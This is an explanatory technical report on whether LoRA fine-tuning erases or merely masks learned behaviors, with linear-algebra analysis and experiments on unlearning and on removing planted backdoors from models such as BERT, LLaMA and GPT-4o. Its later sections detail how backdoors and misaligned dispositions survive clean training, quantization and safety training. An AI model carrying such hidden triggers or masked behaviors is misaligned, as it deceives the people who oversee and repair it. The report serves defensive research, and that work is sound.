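# Can low-rank fine-tuning erase a learned behavior, or only mask it?

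## Low-rank fine-tuning, and what erasing and masking mean

Low-rank fine-tuning is a way to change what a trained neural network does that takes relatively little compute. The developer leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. Most users want to teach a model a new task, but *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also lists "unlearning", the removal of something already learned, among the method's newer uses. Suppose a company's language model has learned to give reckless medical advice. An engineer trains a small correction on a few thousand sensible answers, and the reckless advice stops. A colleague asks whether the habit is gone.

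Whether fine-tuning erased a behavior or only masked it matters because people keep using and changing the model afterward. Customers phrase questions in ways the engineer never tried, an operations team may compress the weights to save memory, and if the weights are public, other people may train the model further. Any of these might bring back a masked behavior, but none should bring back one that was erased.

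### How a low-rank update works

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies these lists by weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers learned in training. Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on a narrower set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed changing far less. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, their method (short for "low-rank adaptation") uses

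W' = W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. W stays frozen, and training adjusts only A and B. The constant α sets how strongly the correction counts; the whole factor α/r is often written s. B starts at zero, so BA is zero too and the model begins exactly as it was.

Of the two thin matrices, A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into an adjustment to the layer's output. Any part of the input that A maps to zero passes through W as it did before.

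*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 4096 by 4096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 each, so the engineer trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original count. The engineer also chooses which matrices to correct. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices in each layer, but engineers now commonly adapt all the main matrices. According to the *lora primer*, documentation from the AI company Thinking Machines, attention-only LoRA does worse even with the same number of trained parameters.

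LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach similar scores, but they change the weights differently. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on code and mathematics produced weight changes with a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA settings. LoRA also disturbed the base model less. After instruction training on code, a rank-64 LoRA model averaged 0.509 on three tests of general language ability, against 0.414 for the fully fine-tuned model. This is an advantage when teaching a model to program, but a weak reason for concern when trying to remove something the base model knows. It is weak because the experiment did not try to remove the abilities that survived. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structure. However, Thinking Machines reports that LoRA matches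 full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks.

A finding about one kind of update may therefore not hold for the other. In any experiment on removing a behavior, it matters which kind researchers used to teach the behavior, which they used to try to remove it, and which they used to try to bring it back.

### Merged and detachable adapters

The trained pair of matrices is an adapter, and a developer can store it in two ways. The first is to keep it separate from the frozen weights, so that it can be detached. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of such adapters on one base model. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* documents a widely used software library in which a single command switches off every adapter and returns the base model. The second way is to merge the adapter into the weights by computing W' once and storing it, so that the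 model runs with no extra delay. Hu and colleagues point out that anyone who has the adapter can undo the merge by subtracting BA. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* describes one merging command that keeps a copy of the adapter and another that does not. Discarding the copy gives little protection if the base model is public, because subtracting W from W' recovers the correction, apart from some rounding error.

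Removing an adapter restores the original computation, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) notes about the removable adapter it proposes for unlearning. This does not show that adapters can only mask a behavior, because full fine-tuning is just as reversible for anyone who saved the old weights. Whether the running model W' still contains the behavior is a separate question from whether someone still has W. The literature does not always separate the two. *Erase to Retain* (2025), on medical image analysis, calls LoRA a "subspace erasure mechanism" and, in the same sentence, a "controllable knob" for forgetting, which suggests that the forgetting can be reversed.

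### Where the behavior sits

The engineer's chances depend on where the medical model keeps its habit.

The model may have learned the habit in its original training or in a round of full fine-tuning. In either case the habit is stored in the frozen weights, and deleting the new adapter is certain to bring it back. With the adapter in place, the correction may cancel the part of W that produces the reckless advice, or it may only bypass that part on the kinds of input the engineer trained on. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, holds that true removal often requires modifying all of a model's parameters. If that were always so, low-rank updates could not erase a habit stored in the frozen weights, but "often" allows for behaviors that depend on only a few directions in the weights.

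The habit may instead have come from an earlier adapter, such as one a contractor trained on bad data. If that adapter is still separate and the base model didn't already have the habit, the engineer can erase the habit completely by deleting the adapter. That restores the model from before it learned the habit, so the erasure hardly needs testing. If someone has merged the adapter into the base model, its changes are part of the weights that stay frozen when the next adapter is trained, and the engineer can no longer simply delete it.

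Deleting the adapter also removes everything else it learned, so people often prefer to train it further. *MAAT* (2026) starts from a fine-tuned adapter over a frozen base and trains it to make the unwanted answers less likely, while limiting the damage to answers worth keeping. It then zeroes some of the adapter's rank dimensions and subtracts others tied to the unwanted data. Negating the whole adapter serves as a baseline. Further training could erase the behavior, because A and B are free to move to the values they would have had without the bad data, but nothing guarantees that they will. The training objective rewards outputs that look right, and many settings of A and B can produce those outputs while retaining part of the unwanted behavior.

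### Erasing, masking and the tests between them

Fine-tuning erases a behavior if the resulting model shows it no more readily, under any test, than a comparable model that never learned it. It masks the behavior if the model stops showing it under ordinary tests but the mechanism that produces it remains in the weights.

The first definition follows the stricter usage in research on unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should apply only where someone can name a forget set, the exact data whose influence is to go. The standard is then a model trained from scratch on everything else. In their notation an unlearning method succeeds if

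Dist(L(Θ'), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

where Θ' is the altered model, Θ_R the retrained one, L the spread of models that random training can produce, Dist some measure of distance and τ a tolerance. The distance may compare weights or behavior; the definition of erasing used here compares behavior. A consequence that is easy to miss is that the target is seldom zero. A model that never saw a document may still guess some of its contents, so a model that refuses every question on the subject has overshot.

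Some outcomes fall between the two definitions. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes: suppression of outputs, a real but partial weakening of the internal representation, and true forgetting. They conclude that no method they reviewed, including low-rank ones, achieves true forgetting.

"Under any test" is a demand that nobody can finish checking. Tests can expose a mask, and a fix that survives stronger ones earns more confidence. In rough order of strength they are:

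1. Ordinary prompts: ask what a normal user or a standard evaluation would ask.
2. Prompts resembling the original training data: imitate its topic, format or wording.
3. Compression: store the weights at lower precision and ask again.
4. Brief further training, or a relearning test: train the fixed model a little more and see whether the behavior returns.
5. Comparison with a never-learned control: put a comparable model that never learned the behavior through the same relearning test.

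Each test requires more than the one before, from a chat window for the first to the weights, training data and a second model for the last. Passing an early test is weak evidence that a model will pass the later ones, because a fix only needs to change what was exercised in its training.

Ordinary prompts are the plainest case. If the engineer trained on everyday conversations, then everyday conversations are where the change is most likely to show. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct. On standard questions the harmful answers fell to nearly zero. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python code, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher, against 0% for a GPT-4o without any of this training.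 The repair had plainly done most of its job, and 0.41% is a small remainder. It is also a remainder that the standard questions would have missed. (The training ran through OpenAI's own service, so the result cannot be credited to low-rank or to full updates.)

Output tests can miss much more than that. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by trying to restore the "forgotten" category through adjustments to features in the middle of the network. They largely succeeded for most of the methods.

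Quantization, the usual way to compress a model, rounds each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values. With N bits, the gap between allowed values is the largest weight in the block divided by 2^(N−1). If the largest weight is 0.8, the gap at 4 bits is 0.1, and a fix that moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 is lost because both values round to 0.3. At 8 bits the gap is sixteen times finer and the change survives. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested full-parameter unlearning methods that also try to protect the model's general ability. The models kept on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

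LoRA should do better here because it tolerates higher learning rates, which let it change the weights more. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, merged unlearning adapters into Llama-2-7B before quantizing it, and the forgetting mostly held. With one method, the score for reciting the Harry Potter books word for word rose only from 16.8 to 17.0 after quantization. Their comparison with full fine-tuning is less convincing, because it left little recovery for LoRA to prevent. Zhang and colleagues had reported that one full-parameter method, applied to the same books, went from retaining 13% of the knowledge to 89% after quantization. When Abitante and colleagues ran that method, the score for questions about the books instead fell from 34.6 to 23.6.

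Surviving compression is evidence that the update was large, but it doesn't show that the update erased the behavior, because a large mask would survive too. An adapter kept separately at full precision is never rounded during compression.

Further training is harder to withstand because it can rebuild whatever the fix disrupted. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that unlearning mostly changed the dominant components of a model's internal representations, roughly the directions that account for most of the variation, and that relearning mostly restored those same components. This happened under both full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64, so switching to low-rank updates does not by itself remove the vulnerability to relearning.

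Still, the return of a behavior after a little training does not by itself show that the behavior was masked rather than erased. A capable model can learn a new fact from a handful of examples, so it can also relearn one that was erased. Distinguishing masking from erasure requires a control that measures how fast a model that never learned the behavior picks it up from the same training.

Controls also reveal errors in simpler measurements. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on 1,000 texts, then applied several methods for removing the influence of 200 of them. As a control, they trained separate adapters on only the other 800. A common measure of forgetting is how well a score distinguishes the removed texts from texts the model never saw, with 0.5, or chance, taken as a sign of forgetting. On a benchmark of book excerpts, the control models scored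 0.122 and 0.257, so by this measure they had failed to forget texts they were never fine-tuned on. (The base models had probably seen these books in their original training, which the experiment did not change.) The comparison texts seem to have caused the problem, at least for the second model, which scored 0.523 when they came from the same source as the removed texts.

The opposite error also occurred. On a benchmark of scientific abstracts, four settings of one removal method scored near chance, but their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on the material they were supposed to keep rose at least twelvefold, so the method had damaged the models broadly instead of making them forget selectively. No approximate method passed all the checks on that benchmark. Each setting had three runs, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the failure may not extend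 to larger models.

### What counts as a behavior

"Behavior" here covers a fact the model can state, a skill it can apply, a response to a specific trigger, and a general disposition such as recklessness. We have no reason to expect the same fix to work on all of them.

Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained on worked math solutions that its developer had no right to use. It is easy to make the model fail on those same problems. But if the solutions also improved its mathematical reasoning in general, that skill may well remain. It should remain only if a model trained without the solutions would also have it. Erasing a disposition raises a different difficulty, because "stop being harmful" describes a policy rather than a set of documents.

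The degree of removal needed also depends on what is being removed. Shankar and colleagues judge suppression sufficient for copyrighted text, where the worry is verbatim copying, but say personal data calls for weakening the internal representation. For hazardous knowledge and for backdoors, which are planted responses to a hidden trigger, they ask for true forgetting, because a determined attacker may have the weights. They also expect backdoors to resist removal the most, which experiments can test. Removal is unusually easy to check for planted behaviors, because the experimenter can keep a copy of the model from before the planting. For a fact or skill that a large model learned in its original training, the matching control would require repeating that training without the relevant data, which almost nobody can afford.

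## Theory: what a low-rank update can remove from a weight matrix

The rank of an update does not determine whether it erased a behavior or masked it, and a 2×2 weight matrix is enough to show this. Let W have rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), and let the larger output determine what the model does. An ordinary input, (1, 0), produces (3, 0), so the first output is larger. The trigger direction, v = (0, 1), produces Wv = (1, 2), so the second output is larger and the model shows the unwanted behavior.

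Two rank-one updates can repair W. The deleting update, −Wvvᵀ, has rows (0, −1) and (0, −2). It gives W'v = (0, 0), so this matrix no longer responds to the trigger. The outvoting update has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). It raises the first output's response to the trigger from 1 to 3, which gives W'v = (3, 2). The first output is now larger than the second, but the second output's response is still 2.

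Ordinary prompts cannot tell the repaired matrices apart, because both still turn (1, 0) into (3, 0). The updates are also about the same size (2.2 and 2.0, taking the square root of the sum of squared entries). The difference appears when something else changes. Suppose that later training on an unrelated task shrinks the first row by 40%:

| Matrix | Ordinary input | Trigger | Trigger after the first row shrinks |
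|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (0.6, 2) |
| After the deleting update | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After the outvoting update | (3, 0) | (3, 2) | (1.8, 2) |

The ordinary input still gets the right answer, now with an output of (1.8, 0). But the trigger works again in the outvoted matrix, although nobody trained the model on the trigger.

Deleting a response is not quite the same as erasing a behavior. Suppose the matrix had rows (3, 1) and (0, 0) before someone planted the trigger. A control that never learned the trigger then maps v to (1, 0), so its second output must rise by more than 1 to exceed the first. In the deleted matrix any increase is enough, so a relearning test could bring the trigger back sooner than in the control. The update that restores the control exactly, with rows (0, 0) and (0, −2), also has rank one.

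Restoring a matrix to its earlier state always requires an update of the same rank as the original change. A second rank-16 adapter can therefore completely undo a merged rank-16 adapter if the engineer knows what to subtract. If the behavior came from full fine-tuning, exact reversal may require a much higher rank, since Biderman and colleagues measured high-rank changes from full fine-tuning.

### How much rank a deletion needs

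Most behaviors respond to more than one input direction. Write all the relevant directions as the columns of a matrix V. An update Δ deletes the response to all of them if (W + Δ)V = 0, which means ΔV = −WV. Multiplying by V cannot raise the rank of Δ, so

rank(Δ) ≥ rank(WV).

The bound is tight because the update Δ = −WVV⁺ reaches it. Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and VV⁺ keeps the part of an input that lies in the span of V's columns and removes the rest. When V is a single unit vector v, the update is −Wvvᵀ, the deleting update given earlier.

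The bound depends on the number of linearly independent responses, which may be smaller than the number of triggers. If we add a third input to the example so that the rows become (3, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 4), the second and third inputs produce (1, 2) and (2, 4). These responses point in the same direction, so a rank-one update with rows (0, −1, −2) and (0, −2, −4) removes both.

Whether rank(WV) is small for a real behavior has to be tested. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the common reason to expect that it is, which is that the knowledge to remove usually occupies a small subspace of what the model knows. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) provides some direct evidence for planted triggers. It tested a method that analyzes each weight matrix and removes suspect directions, a change whose rank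 is at most the number removed. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, removing three directions left several of four backdoors with a high attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that get the planted response). Removing ten or more brought the rate to 0% for all four. The method also worked when the attacker had fine-tuned the full model, so a fairly low-rank edit can stop a backdoor planted by a full update.

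Enough rank does not guarantee that a clean deletion exists, because the update must also leave other responses unchanged. In the two-by-two example, suppose the engineer wants to delete the response to (0, 1) and keep the response to (1, 1), which is (4, 2). The rank-one update with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) does both, but it also makes an unintended change to the response to (1, 0), from (3, 0) to (4, 2). If the engineer must keep the responses to both (1, 0) and (1, 1), the deletion is impossible. The trigger (0, 1) is the difference between those two inputs, so the response to it must remain (4, 2) − (3, 0) = (1, 2). Full fine-tuning of this matrix would fail for the same reason. A real repair is less constrained, since it only needs to keep the right output ranked highest, but the overlap between wanted and unwanted inputs still limits it at any rank.

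### When a behavior is spread over many layers

Engineers usually put adapters on many matrices at once, and the ranks can add up. Zeng and Lee (2023) proved this in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* for a chain of L purely linear layers, whose overall effect is the product of their matrices. Rank-R updates to every layer can change that product by a matrix of rank up to RL, so rank-16 adapters on 32 layers could together make a change of rank 512. If E is the desired change to the product, the smallest error the updates can leave is the (RL + 1)th singular value of E. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions, from strongest to weakest.

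Unlike such chains, language models have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so an input x leaves the layer as x + Wx. After the deleting update to W, the trigger v leaves as v + 0 = (0, 1). The layer no longer responds to the trigger, but the trigger direction passes unchanged to the next layer, which may also respond to it. Full deletion then needs rank(WV) in every matrix that responds separately. The directions in V also differ from layer to layer, and each edit changes the input to later layers.

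Masking a behavior may take a much smaller update than erasing it, because one correction near the end of the network can outweigh the combined effect of earlier layers, however many contribute to the unwanted output. This gives some reason to expect small updates to mask behaviors that are spread across many layers rather than erase them, though it doesn't prove this for any particular model.

Small changes can also build up with depth. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, analyzed a toy model that applies the same attention head at every layer. Token representations gather into clusters as they pass through it, and movement of the clusters stands in for forgetting. A small enough low-rank update leaves the clusters near their old positions. Above a threshold in the update's size, or past a critical depth,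 the tokens gather somewhere else. In one version of the model, the old arrangement is stable if

gap + a > 2‖b‖ + ‖E‖.

Here, gap is the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of the head's value matrix, and a is how much the update strengthens the leading direction. The vector b describes how the update tilts that direction toward the others, and E (a different matrix from Zeng and Lee's) describes the update's effect within those other directions. Rank does not appear in the condition, although a higher-rank update can violate it in more ways. In this model, forgetting results from general disturbance, because the update is not aimed at one behavior.

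### What enough rank can represent

Zeng and Lee then turned to nonlinear networks, and their main theorem counts against the idea that low-rank updates can only mask a behavior. The theorem covers a frozen, fully connected network that has the same width D as a target network and M layers for each of the target's layers. It shows that there exist adapters of high enough rank that make the frozen network compute exactly what the target computes, on every input in a bounded range. For randomly drawn weights, rank D/M is enough. Zeng and Lee tested this on networks of width 16 with two frozen layers per target layer, and the error fell to nearly zero at the predicted rank of 8.

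This applies to erasure when the target is the control model that never learned the behavior. Adapters of sufficient rank can turn the model into that control, which is erasure in the strictest sense. The *SoK* survey states that true removal often requires modifying all parameters. A low-rank update can do this, since even a rank-one update can change every entry of a matrix.

For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, Zeng and Lee showed that adapters with a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) can turn a model into any other of the same size. With an embedding size of 4096, that is rank 2048, and A and B together hold as many numbers as the matrix they correct. The rank is this high because the guarantee covers targets that have nothing in common with the frozen model. A lower rank is enough when the target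 is close. For two fully connected networks of equal depth, the rank needed depends on the rank of the difference between their matrices. This favors removing a backdoor that someone planted with a small adapter, since the planted change has low rank. Removing knowledge from the original training probably takes a higher rank, because a model trained separately without that knowledge would tend to have different weights throughout.

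The theorem also has conditions that matter in practice. It assumes the bias terms (constants that each layer adds) can change too, and its transformer version omits skip connections. Most importantly, it proves that suitable adapters exist but doesn't establish whether training would find them.

### What training finds

Engineers often choose a rank by training adapters of several sizes and comparing the scores. A poor score at low rank could mean that the adapter lacked capacity or that it was harder to train, and the comparison does not show which. Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, isolated capacity by fixing a target for one attention head and bounding the smallest error that any rank-r update to its queries could achieve. Under the assumptions of the main theorem, the bounds depend on

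T_r = the sum of σ_j² over all j > r,

where the σ_j are the singular values of the target update after weighting each direction by how much the task's inputs use it. Directions that the task never uses drop out. One example in the paper has a target update whose largest direction no task input activates, and the best low-rank approximation leaves that direction out. (The bounds concern where the head directs its attention, and they do not extend to the model's final answers.)

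Ignoring unused directions makes sense for most purposes, but it can leave a backdoor in place, because an attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary inputs rarely contain.

Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the exact version for the training loss in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the inputs that reach the adapted matrix, one for each training example. If the rest of the network is frozen, any two updates T with the same product TH have the same training loss. In the two-by-two case, if every training input is a multiple of (1, 0), then TH = 0 for the deleting update, the outvoting update and no update at all, so all three have the same training loss.

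Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favors leaving the response to an unseen trigger unchanged. For LoRA, it amounts to a penalty on the sum of the update's singular values. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues' argument implies that if an update is optimal under this penalty, it remains optimal after removing the part that acts only on directions outside the training inputs. Some optimal update therefore leaves the response to an unseen trigger unchanged, but gradient training may not find that update. LoRA's matrix A normally starts with random entries, so Av is seldom zero, and as B grows, the response to v shifts by sBAv. This shift is a by-product of what B learned for the task, so there is no reason for it to counteract the backdoor.

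Real triggers share some features with ordinary text, so clean training affects them somewhat. But the difficulty also arises without LoRA. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) studied ordinary fine-tuning on clean data and found the same mismatch between the goal of removing a backdoor and an objective that measures only clean performance. Backdoored models often stayed in a "backdoor region", where the planted response remains strong.

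An engineer who has examples of the unwanted behavior can put the right directions into H, but the training loss still doesn't measure whether the behavior has been deleted. If the engineer trains on the trigger v itself, with the first output as the correct answer, gradient descent on the standard classification loss raises the correct output and lowers the wrong one by equal amounts. The response moves from (1, 2) through (2, 1) to (3, 0) and onward, and the loss keeps falling. The response never equals the control's (1, 0), and its final value depends on when the engineer stops training.

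Low rank also restricts which part of a correction can be applied to W. *LUNE* (2025), which presents an unlearning method that trains adapters on negative examples, analyzes a single training step. To a first approximation, the step changes W by the full gradient projected onto a low-rank subspace set by A and B. The paper presents this as an advantage because directions outside the subspace, which may hold unrelated abilities, largely survive. By the same reasoning, any part of the unwanted behavior outside the subspace would largely survive too.

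The amount of data sets a further limit. In *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied one attention layer whose tokens have D dimensions. Pre-training uses a number of examples proportional to D², and rank-one fine-tuning uses a number proportional to D. The smaller dataset is enough to learn one new direction but too small to recover the high-rank pretrained part, which stays frozen and acts as background noise during fine-tuning. Duranthon and colleagues expect the fine-tuned model to do worse on its original task because the new term acts like noise there. Performance would then fall even though the old weights remain complete. Their setup excludes deletion because the update has the form wwᵀ, which can strengthen a direction in the attention matrix but never weaken one.

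### Cancellation, dominance and the scaling threshold

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, name the two kinds of repair and ask how large an update the second kind needs. In their setting an attacker plants a backdoor with full fine-tuning, and a user then trains a LoRA adapter on clean data. They write the result as

W' = W_clean + W_pois + sΔW,

where W_pois is the part of the frozen weights that serves the backdoor and ΔW = BA. In direct cancellation, ΔW counteracts W_pois, as the deleting update did. In task dominance, ΔW strengthens the correct answer until it outweighs the planted one. Luong and Chen set cancellation aside because it requires finding the backdoor's directions, which is usually hard without extra tools. For dominance they derive a threshold for the scale s:

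s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

The symbols refer to a single linear classifier whose inputs have length one:

- σ_pre is the largest singular value of the frozen matrix, the most that it can stretch any input.
- σ_Δ is the largest singular value of ΔW, before scaling.
- ρ_bd is how strongly the frozen matrix prefers the attacker's label to the correct one on a triggered input, as a fraction of the strongest preference that σ_pre allows.
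- ρ_eff is ρ_cl − ρ_tr, and it must be positive. On clean inputs the update favors the correct label by at least the fraction ρ_cl of what σ_Δ allows, and adding the trigger changes this by at most the fraction ρ_tr.

In the derivation, the margin is the correct label's score minus the score of the attacker's label. Up to a shared constant factor, the frozen matrix contributes −ρ_bd σ_pre to the margin and the update contributes at least s ρ_eff σ_Δ, so the margin is positive once s exceeds s*.

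If σ_pre = 10, σ_Δ = 0.2, ρ_bd = 0.5 and ρ_eff = 0.25, the threshold for the scale α/r is (0.5/0.25) × (10/0.2) = 100. These values are illustrative, though Luong and Chen did find that real LoRA updates have much smaller singular values than the frozen weights. They used a scale of 2 for the language models BERT and RoBERTa and 1 for LLaMA. At a scale of 2, the update is guaranteed to contribute only 0.1 toward a deficit of 5.

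Rank affects the formula only through s and σ_Δ. This is why Luong and Chen claim that LoRA's weakness against backdoors comes mainly from the size and direction of its updates. But raising s is a crude remedy. At s = 100, the scaled update's largest singular value is 20, twice that of the frozen matrix, so the update can easily distort ordinary answers too.

Luong and Chen call the backdoor "forgotten" once s passes the threshold. Beyond that point, the correct label outscores the attacker's on triggered inputs. W_pois is still in the weights at full strength, so the threshold is a condition for masking, as this report uses the term.

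Their proposed method, RoRA, moves even further from cancellation. One of its penalties pushes the update toward W_preᵀΔW = 0, where W_pre is the frozen matrix. If the update met this condition exactly, its outputs would all be perpendicular to those of W_pre, and it could not cancel any of the backdoor, because canceling a response means producing its opposite. RoRA also rescales the trained update until its largest singular value matches that of the frozen matrix. In the worked example, this gives s = 50, half the threshold s*. With this rescaling, s exceeds s* only if ρ_eff is greater than ρ_bd, and Luong and Chen rely on RoRA's penalties to bring ρ_eff close to 1.

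The proof in the paper's appendix contains an error that is easy to repair. Assumption A1 puts the frozen matrix's margin at or below −ρ_bd σ_pre (again without the shared factor), so the backdoor is at least that strong. But the proof uses A1 as if it put the margin at or above that value. If the true fraction in the example is 0.9, A1 still holds with ρ_bd = 0.5, and the formula still gives a threshold of 100. At s = 101, however, the guaranteed total is −9 + 5.05 = −3.95, so the trigger may still win. The threshold is valid if ρ_bd is the exact fraction or an upper limit on it. Setting ρ_bd to 1 is always safe, because no margin can be below −σ_pre, and it raises the threshold in the example to 200.

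A1 as printed does support a different result, which Luong and Chen do not state. The update contributes at most sσ_Δ, so it cannot dominate unless s exceeds ρ_bd σ_pre/σ_Δ. That threshold is 25 in the example, so at the usual scale of 2 the trigger's effect is still larger than the update's. Between 25 and 200, the outcome depends on the backdoor's actual strength and how closely the update opposes it.

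## Experiments with planted triggers

Researchers who plant a backdoor choose both the trigger and the response, so they know exactly what behavior to look for, which is rare in studies of what a model has learned. They can add the trigger to a few hundred inputs and count how often the planted response appears, then run the same inputs without the trigger to check that the response doesn't appear. They can also use the model from before they planted the backdoor as a control.

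Ordinary training data seldom contains the trigger, so these experiments may overstate how hard it is to remove a behavior that everyday prompts bring out.

### Training on clean data

The simplest experiment is to backdoor a model, fine-tune it on clean data and see whether the trigger still works. Luong and Chen did this with BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. They planted each backdoor by full fine-tuning on 1,500 poisoned examples and confirmed that the attack success rate was above 95%. The triggers included a rare word and a fixed sentence. They then trained the models on clean data to judge whether movie reviews (SST-2) or customer reviews (CR) were positive, or whether sentences were grammatical (CoLA). They assumed the attacker does not have the user's data, so they took the poisoned examples from a different dataset than the clean ones.

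The table gives attack success rates for the rare-word trigger after clean training with LoRA, full fine-tuning, or RoRA (Luong and Chen's modified low-rank method). The adapters had rank 8 for BERT and RoBERTa and rank 16 for LLaMA.

| Model | Task | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 99.70% | 77.63% | 7.48% |
| BERT | CR | 92.58% | 43.17% | 2.70% |
| BERT | CoLA | 100% | 99.62% | 4.85% |
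| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 99.74% | 13.75% | 6.49% |
| RoBERTa | CR | 99.93% | 46.08% | 7.28% |
| RoBERTa | CoLA | 100% | 99.86% | 5.69% |
| LLaMA | SST-2 | 100% | 33.66% | 2.31% |
| LLaMA | CR | 100% | 99.58% | 4.37% |
| LLaMA | CoLA | 100% | 100% | 30.24% |

Luong and Chen followed the setup of *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) and took their LoRA and full fine-tuning figures from it. The RoRA figures are the best of several runs, which makes RoRA look somewhat better, but not by enough to explain the gaps. On SST-2, RoRA lowered the attack success rate on LLaMA to 2.31%. An unpoisoned LLaMA gets about 4% of clean SST-2 examples wrong after LoRA training, so the remaining successes may just be ordinary mistakes.

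Full fine-tuning did not reliably remove backdoors, although the SST-2 results alone suggest that it does and that low-rank updates leave them in place. Even though it could change every weight, full fine-tuning left the backdoor almost untouched on CoLA in all three models, and on CR in LLaMA. With the fixed-sentence trigger, the backdoor also remained at 98% to 100% on CoLA.

Low rank can't be the whole cause of LoRA's failure, because RoRA is also low-rank and did better than full fine-tuning in every row. Some other low-rank variants sometimes did better too. For BERT on SST-2, PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA left attack success rates of 42.57%, 56.11% and 35.09%, compared with 77.63% for full fine-tuning. Against the sentence trigger, however, all three stayed above 99%.

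The small number of trainable parameters may be part of the reason the triggers survive fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues attributed the survival to this, with some evidence from two methods that train artificial prompt tokens instead of weight corrections. On RoBERTa, the method with more trainable parameters left an average attack success rate of 58.83%, and the one with fewer left 90.43%.

The backdoor's survival also depended on the attacker's data. In a second set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues let the attacker plant the backdoor using the user's own dataset. Full fine-tuning of LLaMA on SST-2 had cut the sentence trigger's success rate to 14.19% when the attacker used other movie reviews, but the rate stayed at 99.67% when the attacker used SST-2 itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites less when its data match what the model has already seen. That makes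 sense, because a model that already fits the data changes little when trained on them. But it does not explain the failure on CoLA, where the attacker used movie reviews labeled by sentiment, which is a different task. I know of no settled explanation for that result.

### How RoRA suppresses a trigger

RoRA extends LoRA with the penalty on overlap with the frozen matrix, the rescaling after training (which Luong and Chen applied only to the top three layers), and dropout. The dropout randomly switches off about a tenth of the frozen weights at a time during training, so that the low-rank update has to learn more of the task by itself.

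Luong and Chen tested dropout and the penalty separately on SST-2 and found that dropout generally reduced attack success more. For LLaMA with the sentence trigger, dropout alone lowered attack success from 100% to 12.76%, while the penalty alone left it at 98.35%. The full method reached 11.88%, barely better than dropout alone. For RoBERTa with the same trigger, dropout alone left attack success at 65.68%, while the full method lowered it to 17.05%. The penalty helped most with the rare-word trigger on RoBERTa, where it alone lowered attack success to 13.42%.

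The ablation does not include rescaling alone, but Luong and Chen separately scaled up an ordinary LoRA update to LLaMA after training. Attack success stayed near its maximum at small and moderate scales and then dropped sharply, as their scaling threshold predicts. At a scale of 128, accuracy on clean inputs also fell.

The right settings are hard to choose in practice. With 5% dropout instead of 10%, RoRA left the attack success rate on LLaMA at 54.13%, although accuracy on clean inputs stayed high. Someone who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, so they could not tell the failed repair from the successful one.

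Luong and Chen did not run a relearning test, so their results do not show whether RoRA erased the backdoor or masked it. Masking seems more likely because RoRA was designed to outweigh the backdoor.

### Training without a rank limit

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behavior and trains the model against it. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behavior could persist through all of these methods. They are not limited to low-rank updates, so an adapter's low rank cannot be the general reason that backdoors survive.

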